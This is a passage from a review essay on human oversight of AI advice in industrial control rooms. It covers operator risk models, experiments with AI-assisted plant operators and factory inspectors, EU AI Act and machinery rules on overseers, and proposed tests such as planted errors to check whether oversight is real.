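If *STA* is a multiplier, its upper limit causes a more practical problem, because even the worst misalignment can only double the calculated risk. In the compressor calculation, letting the operator's failure rate depend on alarm floods raised the yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, but the highest *STA* would raise it only to 1 in 5,000. The lower end has no such limit, so a company could award itself a score of 0.05 and divide its calculated risk by twenty. A safety method should be able to increase the calculated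 risk for a bad arrangement at least as much as it can reduce it for a good one.

Flehmig and colleagues define the multiplication sign as "interaction", so a defender of the equation could treat *STA* as a rating reported alongside the risk figure instead of a multiplier. That would remove the problem with the limit, but the equation would no longer produce a number.

### Refuelling a ship with liquid hydrogen

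The proposal's only example is a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. The warning gives control-room operators a chance to intervene before a costly automatic emergency shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues compare a basic design with one that adds two safeguards, a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data.

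A conventional analysis would usually count both additions as improvements, because the AI would miss fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that they could also increase the risk. Operators may not understand the monitor, they have more to learn, and they need a rule for what to do when the monitor and the AI disagree. The warning is sound and useful, but the case contains no scores or risk figures. Flehmig and colleagues conclude only that the risk could rise or fall, and they acknowledge that the demonstration is not a formal validation.

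An ordinary event tree can express the same concern. Let *b* be the chance that the AI predicts a dangerous leak, *c* the chance that operators then respond correctly, and *d* the chance that the emergency shutdown fails. The chance of an accident after such a leak is

*d*(1 − *bc*).

With invented numbers, and a shutdown that fails one time in a hundred, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | AI predicts the leak | Operators respond correctly | Accidents per 10,000 dangerous leaks |
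|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 90% | 28 |
| With safeguards, operators unaffected | 95% | 90% | 14.5 |
| With safeguards, operators confused | 95% | 70% | 33.5 |

The safeguards make the system safer only if operators still respond correctly at least 76% of the time. Confusion multiplies the risk of the safeguarded design by 2.3, which is above the limit for *STA*. The example only needs an operator response that depends on the design, not a new variable. Flehmig and colleagues concede that the traditional equation can include such effects, but worry that analysts will neglect effects that lack their own term. That worry is reasonable, and the three scores could work well as a checklist for estimating *c*.

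| | SPAR-H | SAM | Socio-technical alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents | One task at a time, under eight conditions | Management decisions, the actions they influence and the resulting failures | AI, operators and organisation, as three scores |
| Data needed | A description of the task and an analyst's ratings | Failure statistics and expert estimates of how decisions change actions | Measures that researchers have yet to develop |
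| Output | Probability that a person or crew fails | Probability of an accident under each policy | A rating from 0 to 2, with no rule for calculating it |
| Validation | Blind comparisons with simulator crews, with mixed results | Published applications, but the anaesthesia reductions are untested | One qualitative example |

A company that needs a number today could use SPAR-H for the operator's task and SAM's structure for the rules and targets around it.

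### Is a doubtful number better than none?

An engineer could object that these calculations make guesses look accurate. The three SPAR-H results for the same busy night were 29%, 67% and 91%, so a company that wanted to avoid buying a safeguard could look for an analyst who gave milder ratings. A manager who sees "67%" in a report may not realise that the figure depends on whether somebody rated a screen as poor or misleading. The simulator studies support this objection because trained analysts disagreed even when they had detailed information about the task.

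However, a design that relies on the operator without including a failure rate for them assumes that they never fail. The customary value of 0.1 assumes that operators fail no more often on a busy night than on a quiet one. Both assumptions are also estimates, and they are harder to challenge because nobody has had to defend them. Paté-Cornell adds that verbal judgements such as "low risk" tend to mix evidence with the expert's hopes and fears, and generally do not account for events that make each other more likely, as blocked pipes and alarm floods do.

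Waiting for accident statistics can be worse still. An analysis of the space shuttle's heat shield estimated that the tiles caused about a tenth of the risk of losing a mission, or roughly 1 in 1,000 per flight. One improvement it considered was attaching the insulation on the external fuel tank more securely, so that pieces would not break off and hit the orbiter. One reviewer rejected the study because it was not based on "data", meaning missions already lost because of the tiles. NASA adopted some of the other measures but not this one, and in 2003 a piece of the insulation hit Columbia's left wing and led to the deaths of the crew. One accident cannot confirm the estimate of 1 in 1,000, but the study did not need an accurate figure to identify the danger.

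A plant needs to know whether its decision would change within the range of plausible estimates. If the company relies on the compressor operator to fail no more than one time in ten on a busy night, all three SPAR-H results are above that limit, so it needs to change something whichever is right. If the results had been 5%, 10% and 30%, the disagreement would matter, and the company would need better evidence or a safeguard that did not depend on the operator. Analysts have tended to underestimate failure on the hardest tasks, so low estimates for those tasks deserve more suspicion than high ones.

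Simulator drills can supply some of that evidence. Suppose the plant treats the 67% estimate as equivalent to three earlier drills with two failures. It then runs twelve busy-night drills, and operators fail in two. The combined estimate is four failures in fifteen drills, or 27%. An analyst with more confidence in SPAR-H might treat the original estimate as thirty drills with twenty failures, which would give 22 failures in 42 drills, or 52%. The plant should therefore report the weight it gave to the original estimate along with the result.

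## Does modelling people improve oversight in practice?

Modelling a plant's operators is worth the effort only if the resulting design catches more problems than the plant's usual design would. Busy-night drills don't show this, because they measure only how often operators fail. Most of the available experiments test something easier, either whether AI advice helps operators or whether a model can predict how they will perform. The answer to both is a qualified yes. Neither result shows that modelling improves oversight, because AI advice can help operators whom nobody has modelled, and a prediction changes nothing until somebody acts on it.

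### Four control rooms for one plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared four versions of a control room for a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each version after the first kept the earlier support and added more. The researchers recruited 92 people, 23 for each version, and analysed results from 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25.

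| Group | People analysed | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | Ordinary alarms and paper procedures |
| 2 | 23 | Alarms prioritised by importance |
| 3 | 21 | Procedures on screen instead of on paper |
| 4 | 21 | AI advice |

The AI detected faults early, warned what they could lead to, and cut the written procedure down to the steps needed at that moment.

Participants dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so they also had to regulate a pump. The third fault affected the cooling and set off an alarm flood. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the field was assumed to have made the repair.

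AI advice made people faster at dealing with the first two faults. Group 4 reacted sooner than group 3 and brought the pressure back sooner, and the differences were too large to be plausible as chance. With the second fault, the consequences for the plant were also less severe. The paper gives p-values but no effect sizes, so it is better evidence that people were faster than of how much time they saved. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the support had no effect.)

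However, AI advice did not significantly change the error rate, the share of people who failed to keep the plant under control, for any of the three faults. Nearly everyone in every group succeeded with the first fault, which left little room for improvement. In the alarm flood, where most people failed, the only significant difference between groups 3 and 4 was that people with AI advice acknowledged more alarms.

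The advice may still have helped in a flood. With 21 people in each group, a comparison of error rates has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 40 percentage points. An improvement of 15 points would matter a great deal to a plant, but this experiment would probably have missed it.

Alarm prioritisation was the only addition that significantly reduced errors, and it did so only in the flood (p = 0.034). The two groups set off about the same number of alarms, so the benefit presumably came from making the important ones easier to find. A model of operator workload would predict this pattern, since ranking alarms should matter most when there are too many to read. But Amazu and colleagues made 96 such comparisons between neighbouring groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant even if no form of support had any effect, and this result could easily be one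 of them. The gains in speed from AI advice are much less likely to be due to chance.

### Did AI advice help in the alarm flood?

Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success by fitting two statistical models to the same data. One was a Bayesian network, which represents how variables depend on one another as linked probabilities. The other was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The two models gave very different estimates for the alarm flood.

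| Support | Chance of success, Bayesian network | Chance of success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| All of these and AI advice | 31% | 45% |

According to the network, people did best with prioritised alarms and paper procedures and did worse with screens and AI added, whereas the regression showed that every addition helped. The paper's conclusion follows the network and suggests that familiar, simple paper procedures may have an advantage in very complex situations.

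The regression result depends partly on the researchers' choice to treat the four groups as steps on a single scale with one weight. With everything else equal, such a model can show that more support always helps or always hurts, but not that prioritised alarms help and on-screen procedures hurt. The steady improvement it shows is therefore weak evidence for AI advice. The network doesn't have this restriction, but its drop from 52% to 36% between groups 2 and 3 was not significant in the direct comparison of error rates (p = 0.555). Plant managers could reasonably conclude that they should improve their alarms before buying an AI adviser, but not that they should return to paper procedures.

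### A second analysis, probably of the same people

The experiments by Abbas and colleagues, who also proposed the hidden Markov model of the operator's state, probably involved many of the same people as the later analysis, so the two papers' results should not count as independent confirmations. The papers share several authors and cite the same published dataset, although neither states that the participants overlap. The 47 participants in the experiments used the same simulated plant and faced the same three faults as those in the later analysis. All had on-screen procedures, and about half also had AI advice, which are the conditions of groups 3 and 4 in the later analysis.

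Abbas and colleagues averaged each participant's results over the three faults, which hides any difference between a fault with few alarms and one with an alarm flood. On average, participants with AI advice reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed settings more accurately and reported a lower workload than those without it. The final state of the plant was nearly the same in both groups. The paper compares the groups on a chart without significance tests.

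It also contradicts itself on two points. The results section reports that the group without AI performed better overall, but the discussion reports that the group with AI did. Both sections report that people with AI advice had lower situational awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was happening in the plant, while the abstract and conclusion report an increase. Lower awareness would be a serious drawback, because an operator who recovers from a fault quickly by following instructions, without understanding the fault, is less likely to notice when the instructions are wrong.

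Eye-tracking showed that people given the same advice used it in different ways. Some looked almost only at the AI's instructions, some ignored them and worked from the ordinary procedures, and others compared the two. A model with a single "operator using AI" would leave out this variation. People who departed further from the recommended settings tended to take longer to recover, although this partly reflects the experiment's design, because the researchers treated the recommendations as optimal.

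Neither paper describes giving participants wrong advice, which limits what the experiments can show about oversight. The experiments tested whether people could handle a fault in the plant when they had good advice. The difficult case in the compressor plant is a confident forecast based on a badly fitted sensor, and no participant in the formaldehyde plant had to reject anything like that.

### Factory workers and an AI that makes mistakes

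Inspection makes it easier to study mistaken advice, because researchers can establish whether each product really is defective. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which workers from an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. One group saw only an AI system's assessment of each product. The other also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced the assessment. The heatmap was meant to help workers tell a real scratch from a speck of dust, and overrule the AI when its assessment was based on the wrong part of the image.

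Workers with heatmaps performed 7.7 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). In a second experiment, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays did 4.7 points better with heatmaps. This is stronger evidence than the formaldehyde studies in two respects. The participants did the job for a living, and the AI could be wrong, so the result is relevant to oversight.

It also shows that a design change can improve checking without a formal model of the person who checks. The researchers tested a hypothesis about what inspectors needed to know and did not have to calculate anyone's workload or fatigue. For a problem this contained, with one worker, one image and no manager to consult, an experiment may be quicker and more convincing than a model. In the compressor case, by contrast, a heatmap of the vibration signal might make the operator suspect the sensor, but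 it would not shorten the queue of alarms or change who may stop the machine.

### Can a model predict who will fail?

Amazu and colleagues also used their models to predict which attempts would fail. They used measures from control-room logs, such as the number of alarms, how many screens the person opened and how quickly they responded. The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of attempts correctly. It identified 78% of the failures, and 84% of its failure predictions were right.

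About 28% of attempts failed, so always predicting success would be right about 72% of the time. Most of the failures happened in the alarm flood. Based on the network's estimates, a rule that predicted failure in every flood and success otherwise would be right about 82% of the time, without any information about the operator. Watching what people did therefore added roughly seven percentage points of accuracy over that rule.

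The number of alarms was the best predictor of errors, followed by which fault the person faced. Reaction time had no predictive value. When the researchers added questionnaires, participants' ratings of their own workload and grasp of the situation became important predictors, and the number of alarms dropped out of the model. This supports including workload and information in a model of the operator. Training and familiarity did not help predict errors, but nearly all the participants were students with similar backgrounds, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of experience.

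Timing is a more serious problem for practical use. The model used totals for the whole attempt, including alarms that sounded after things had gone wrong. An overheating reactor sets off alarms, so a high alarm count may be a result of failure as well as a cause. To help the compressor operator, a model would have to give its warning after perhaps five of the twenty minutes, using only what had happened by then.

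The hidden Markov model that Abbas and colleagues fitted to the logs is closer to this, because it updates its estimate as events occur. They report 95.8% accuracy in predicting failure during the alarm flood, and say the model could forecast failure well in advance. Always predicting failure in the flood would have been right about two-thirds of the time. They do not say whether they tested the model on people whose data was not used to build it, and a model usually performs better on the data it was built from. Nobody has yet used the model's warnings in a live experiment, so it is unknown whether extra help at the right moment would enable an operator to recover or only add another message to read.

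### The comparison nobody has made

These experiments give no direct support to the claim that modelling people and organisations produces better oversight, because none of them compared designs made with and without such a model. A direct test would have two teams design the same control room, one working in the usual way and the other using an explicit model of the operator, the planner and the manager. Operators would then use one of the designs without knowing which it was. The formaldehyde groups differed instead in their tools, and the inspection groups in whether they saw heatmaps.

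Such an experiment would need many operators. If operators handled 50% of busy-night faults correctly with the conventional design and 70% with the model-based one, the researchers would need about 93 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is more than most plants employ in their control rooms, so several companies would have to take part, or each operator would have to try both designs with different faults.

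The choice of measures matters as much as the sample size. If the researchers counted only successful recoveries, a design could score better just by making people obey the AI faster. They would have to include some wrong recommendations, then count how many of these the operators caught and how many good ones they rejected. To test a model of the organisation, they would also need someone to play a manager who has an output target and can phone the operator, because a student working alone at a simulator can't show what happens when a manager says no.

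There are understandable reasons why this has not happened. Two design teams will differ in talent as well as method, so a fair test would need several teams on each side. Some benefits of modelling, such as finding that nobody is responsible for reporting refitted sensors, are also visible as soon as the team draws the diagram. A company can see that this gap should be closed without a controlled trial, but it would need one to know whether a more elaborate model, with fatigue curves and estimates of willingness, finds enough further gaps to justify its cost.

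### What people do when asked to oversee

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) found in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that the usual assumption in models of oversight, that the overseer knows what the job is, can fail within minutes. They held workshops with twelve people who had experience marking student work in computer science or psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had already marked 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

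Most participants began by marking everything again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. One said the layout of the answers had made them return to "old habits of grading exams". When asked for better approaches, participants suggested concentrating on answers with full marks or none, on unusual answers, or on cases where an error would make a student fail. Some also suggested checking whatever was easiest or most fun.

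These findings bear on several of the models already described. A designer who assumes that a review takes a quarter of the time of doing the job by hand will badly underestimate the workload if reviewers do the job by hand anyway. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer checks the outputs most likely to be wrong, but a real reviewer who is bored may check the pleasant ones instead. An experienced operator in the compressor plant might diagnose the bearing from scratch after every forecast, which is thorough but feasible only on a quiet night.

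The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark and kept only a button for finishing the whole task, to avoid encouraging people to re-mark everything. In Baum and Laux's terms, they replaced a gate on every decision with a chance to correct some of them. All the groups added ways to sort or filter the answers. They also wanted to know how certain the AI was, what exactly they were responsible for, and what other overseers had found. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with colleagues.

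Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job satisfaction to produce twelve considerations for designers, such as giving overseers varied work and showing them what their interventions achieve. They warn that some of these can conflict. For example, a friendly, human-like AI might make the work less lonely but also make people more inclined to agree with it.

The workshops did not test whether the new interfaces helped anyone find more errors. Marking exams also differs from running a plant, because a marker can put a difficult case aside until the next day. The study is most useful as a source of assumptions to check. Before a team assumes that its simulated operator reviews a forecast in five minutes, it could watch a few real operators review forecasts and see how they spend the time.

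### Researchers and practitioners disagree

If engineers in industry can't use the research on people and organisations, better models will not improve their designs. In *Cyber-physical Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Clemmensen and colleagues reviewed socio-technical research and compared it with interviews with industry experts. They found some agreement but also "fundamental differences". According to Pereira and colleagues, these concerned trust, oversight and control, which the experts experienced differently from how the literature describes them. A model of the overseer has to define these concepts. If researchers define control differently from the plant's staff, their calculations may be correct but describe a job that nobody in the control room does.

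The review concludes that the socio-technical literature gives researchers new ways to look at the human in the loop, but "needs further development before industry experts can effectively use it". This conclusion is a judgement about the literature's usefulness, not a measurement of results.

### From approving to monitoring

Many engineers expect the overseer's job to change. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* in March and April 2026, in fields including telecommunications, defence, cars, banking and energy. The interviews were mainly about using generative AI to develop software, not about operating plants. Nearly all regarded a human in the loop as normal today, and many expected to move to a human on the loop.

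A consultant who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies said that people should "always be in the loop at the start", and that the company can release them step by step as it gains confidence in the system. The consultant also described a company that moved too fast. Its engineers had extended the autonomy of a $5 million vehicle without repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. Because the trial took place in a controlled environment, the engineers learned from the mistake at little cost.

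One reason to expect the change is that, according to several interviewees, AI already produces work faster than people can review it. Approving everything then becomes either a bottleneck or a formality. Monitoring might avoid this, but it requires people who can still recognise a bad result, and some interviewees gave reasons to doubt that they can. An engineer at a bank had seen employees hand over their core thinking to AI and lose the ability to judge its output. Others worried that junior staff would accept suggestions they did not understand, and that companies would eventually run short of experienced reviewers. Bainbridge described the same problem with earlier automation, which took away the practice people needed for the tasks left to them.

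Bosch and colleagues propose that the authority a company gives its AI should match the company's assurance methods, human oversight and workforce skills, among other things, because too much authority creates danger and too little creates pointless work. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. Eighteen interviews can show what experienced people expect and worry about, but not whether monitoring will be safer than approving.

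The consultant's condition for releasing people was confidence in the system, which a company can build by recording how often the AI is right. That record doesn't cover the person who has moved from approving to monitoring. If the compressor plant wanted to replace the operator's stop command with the sixty-second countdown, it would also need to run drills in which some forecasts are wrong, and record how often an operator who is handling other alarms cancels a needless stop in time.

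## What do laws and standards require a design to say about overseers?

EU law will require some companies to have their AI overseen by trained people with enough authority. It does not specify how many mistakes those people must catch, or require drills with wrong forecasts to measure how many they do catch. The main rules are Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, which apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 sets duties for the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, and Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the company that uses it.

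### What the supplier builds in and what the plant adds

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures only have to be "appropriate and proportionate", so a riskier or more autonomous system needs stronger oversight.

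Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists further duties for deployers, such as suspending use if risks or malfunctions appear. The table applies the main duties to the compressor plant, assuming that its AI is high-risk.

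| Duty | Who has it | At the compressor plant | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the output and its limits understandable | Supplier | The operator can see which sensor a forecast relies on | How long a check may take |
| Let people override the output | Supplier | The operator can ignore a recommendation or cancel a countdown | How long the countdown must last |
| Assign competent, trained people with authority and support | Plant | The company names the night operator as overseer | How many other tasks the operator may have |
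| Use relevant and representative input data | Plant | The planner reports that a technician has refitted a sensor | Which role is responsible |
| Suspend use if risks appear | Plant | The production manager can switch off the forecasts | How many false warnings are too many |

Article 26's duty on input data matters in the compressor case because nobody at the plant was responsible for telling the control room about refitted sensors. The article would make the company responsible for the quality of the data it controls, but the company would still have to assign someone to report the refits.

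Article 14 mostly protects an overseer's ability to reject the AI's output. That doesn't help on the busy night, when the forecast is right and the phone call delays the stop. Article 26's requirement for authority is more relevant, but it is unclear whether an operator who has to phone first has the "necessary" authority. A rule that the operator must obey every forecast above 90% confidence would be harder to defend under Article 14, because it would remove the operator's freedom to disregard the output.

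Neither article sets a figure for workload, review time or the share of errors that overseers should catch. The supplier can measure how long a check takes and how early the forecast usually arrives, and the plant can measure the time spent on alarms and phone calls. But neither article explicitly requires either company to use all these times to work out whether the operator can stop the compressor in time.

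A single limit for all high-risk systems would make little sense, since the same articles cover hiring software and gas supply. But lawmakers or standards bodies could require suppliers to state the review time they assumed, and plants to compare it with their own alarm records. Stating the assumed time would fit within the Act's existing duties. According to VDE, providers must verify their oversight measures as part of risk management and give deployers the information they need for oversight in the instructions for use.

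### Is the compressor's AI high-risk?

The plant feeds a gas pipeline, so its AI could be high-risk as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limits this category to companies that a national government has identified as critical under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one plant and not in another. A company doesn't have to tell the supplier whether it has been identified as critical, but it can demand compliance in the purchase contract.

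The software must also protect the infrastructure directly. In its general list, the European Commission includes software that detects worn parts, if skipping maintenance could directly cause physical harm. Yet its only example for gas supply, a predictive maintenance tool for pipelines, falls outside the category because it "does not directly control safety functions" and the existing safety systems work independently. The draft advises assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, which may explain the difference.

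By this reasoning, the bearing forecast would probably not be high-risk if the compressor had an independent automatic trip for excessive vibration. The version with the sixty-second countdown is more likely to be high-risk, because the draft counts software that triggers a safe stop in dangerous conditions as a safety component. Changing from a gate to a switch could therefore make Articles 14 and 26 apply.

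This is reasonable if the law is mainly about what happens when the software fails. But it means the company might have no duty under Article 26 to give the operator training, authority or support, even though the gate design relies on the operator for every stop the AI recommends.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission's May 2026 draft is not binding, and lawmakers have since changed the definition it interprets. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

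The rules exclude software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules just by calling its product an optimiser. The rules would normally exclude a program that proposes next week's production schedule, but they would cover one that sets the compressor's speed if a wrong setting could burst a pipe and no other safeguard would prevent it.

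The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| AI system | Rules about overseers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk system, including a safety component in critical infrastructure | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk system in a regulated product such as a lift | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |
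| High-risk system in machinery | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements to follow | January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Assistance or optimisation software whose failure endangers nobody | Only the general duty to support AI literacy | Already in force |

The duty in the last row applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, but the European Union weakened it. Companies previously had to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

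Many existing systems will also be exempt from the high-risk rules. A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without meeting the rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A plant could therefore buy the compressor software in 2030 and have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Retraining can change which stops the AI recommends, and the exemption could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

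### What machinery law adds

If the compressor's manufacturer builds the AI into the machine as a safety component, the main rules will come from the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It covers new machinery and substantially modified older machines, including those modified through software.

The Machinery Regulation covers workload more directly than Article 14 does. Manufacturers must reduce the operator's fatigue and psychological stress as far as possible. Among other principles, they must consider avoiding a work rate set by the machine and avoiding monitoring that requires long periods of concentration. The second principle is hard to meet in any design that moves the operator from approving each stop to watching an automatic system all night. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way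 that operators understand.

For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless vehicles in a warehouse, the regulation recognises a separate role of supervisor. The machine must give the supervisor an accurate view of its operation and alert them to dangers that need intervention. None of these rules sets a numerical limit, so a manufacturer still has to decide how much monitoring is too much.

The regulation's definition of an operator includes people who install, adjust, maintain or repair a machine. The technician who refitted the vibration sensor would count as one, but the production manager would not. The regulation's duties fall mainly on manufacturers, so they also don't cover the manager's rule about phoning.

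The European Union has instructed the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These must reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 14, so machine makers will have to make oversight possible. The instruction does not include Article 26, which requires employers to assign oversight to competent people with authority. General workplace safety law still requires employers to train people who use machinery, but that does not replace a specific duty to give an AI system's overseer the authority to override it.

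### Standards that are still drafts

A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards could therefore make phrases such as "appropriate and proportionate" more concrete. But the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

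The draft prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but the drafters have since split it into three parts. The version of Part 1 in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers only logging, and Part 2 covers transparency. Human oversight is now in Part 3, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

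Part 3 will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector. DIN says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may be more useful to the compressor software's supplier than to the production manager. Machine makers can also use AI Act standards to show compliance until there are AI standards specific to machinery.

The final version may appear quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the drafters can skip the formal vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome, but they would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If a plant operator had pointed out that the draft gave no method for estimating review time, the first edition might still lack one.

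An international standard offering guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft that was open for comment until 16 February 2026. Following it would not by itself let a company presume compliance with the AI Act, because only harmonised European standards allow that.

### An American rule for pipeline control rooms

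The United States has no equivalent of Articles 14 and 26 for industrial AI, but its federal safety rule for gas pipeline control rooms covers some of what they leave out. The rule applies to the people who monitor and control a pipeline remotely, whatever software they use. The company must define in writing what a controller may decide, and who else can direct or overrule the controller's technical actions. At least once a year, it must also review each controller's workload to make sure it leaves enough time to analyse and react to alarms. Work schedules must leave time for eight hours of continuous sleep.

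A company covered by this rule would have to put the production manager's power to delay a stop in a written procedure and consider whether alarms left the operator enough time to respond. The rule doesn't define "enough" or address problems with AI advice, such as a confident forecast based on a loose sensor. But it shows that a regulator can require companies to examine authority and workload without setting one limit for every control room.

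### Checklist or experiment?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether a company meets Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to ask whether the overseer has adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Researchers could instead watch overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs.

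A checklist is cheap and easy to repeat, but the compressor plant could pass all three checks and still lose the bearing on a busy night because the operator runs out of time. An experiment could reveal this if it included the other alarms and the phone call.

Experiments require expertise in studying people, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has established how often to repeat the experiments, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. This uncertainty is hardest on small companies. But the researchers warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", because a company can always justify its arrangements afterwards.

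Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. This could miss a bad arrangement that the checklist clearly passes. It would be safer to require an experiment whenever a risk assessment relies on the overseer to prevent serious harm. A plant that claims its operator will respond correctly nine times out of ten would then have to produce some evidence. Langer and colleagues argue for a position without testing either method, so their paper doesn't show how much more an experiment would find.

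### Testing the power to intervene

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose measurements that a company could take during normal work. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally reviews the AI's output but cannot in practice judge it independently. To detect this, they suggest measuring the average review time, how many deliberately planted errors reviewers find, and how often reviewers override the AI or refer a decision to someone else. They also recommend setting a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and checking afterwards whether reviewers could change the outcome.

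These measures work best together. Suppose the compressor's AI makes 200 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A careful operator rejects exactly those 10, while a careless one rejects 10 at random and catches an average of only 0.5 errors. Both override 5% of recommendations, so the override rate alone can't distinguish them, but planted errors can. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly point out that if reviewers leave most outputs unchanged, either the AI is very good or the review is a formality.

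Testing operators with planted errors has practical limits. A false forecast on the live system could lead the operator to stop a healthy compressor, so the plant would have to use a simulator or intercept the command. It would also need many trials, because if operators caught 15 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would be about 51% to 91%. Operators who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than usual. Average review time can mislead because long checks on quiet nights can hide rushed ones on busy nights.

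The proposal comes from a perspective article, and its measures still need a trial in a workplace. Its main advantage over a checklist is that it measures authority. The compressor plant could record every request to stop the machine and how long the manager took to answer. If operators made twelve requests in a year and the manager answered only five within two minutes, the plant would know that its overseers often had to wait for the authority they were supposed to have.
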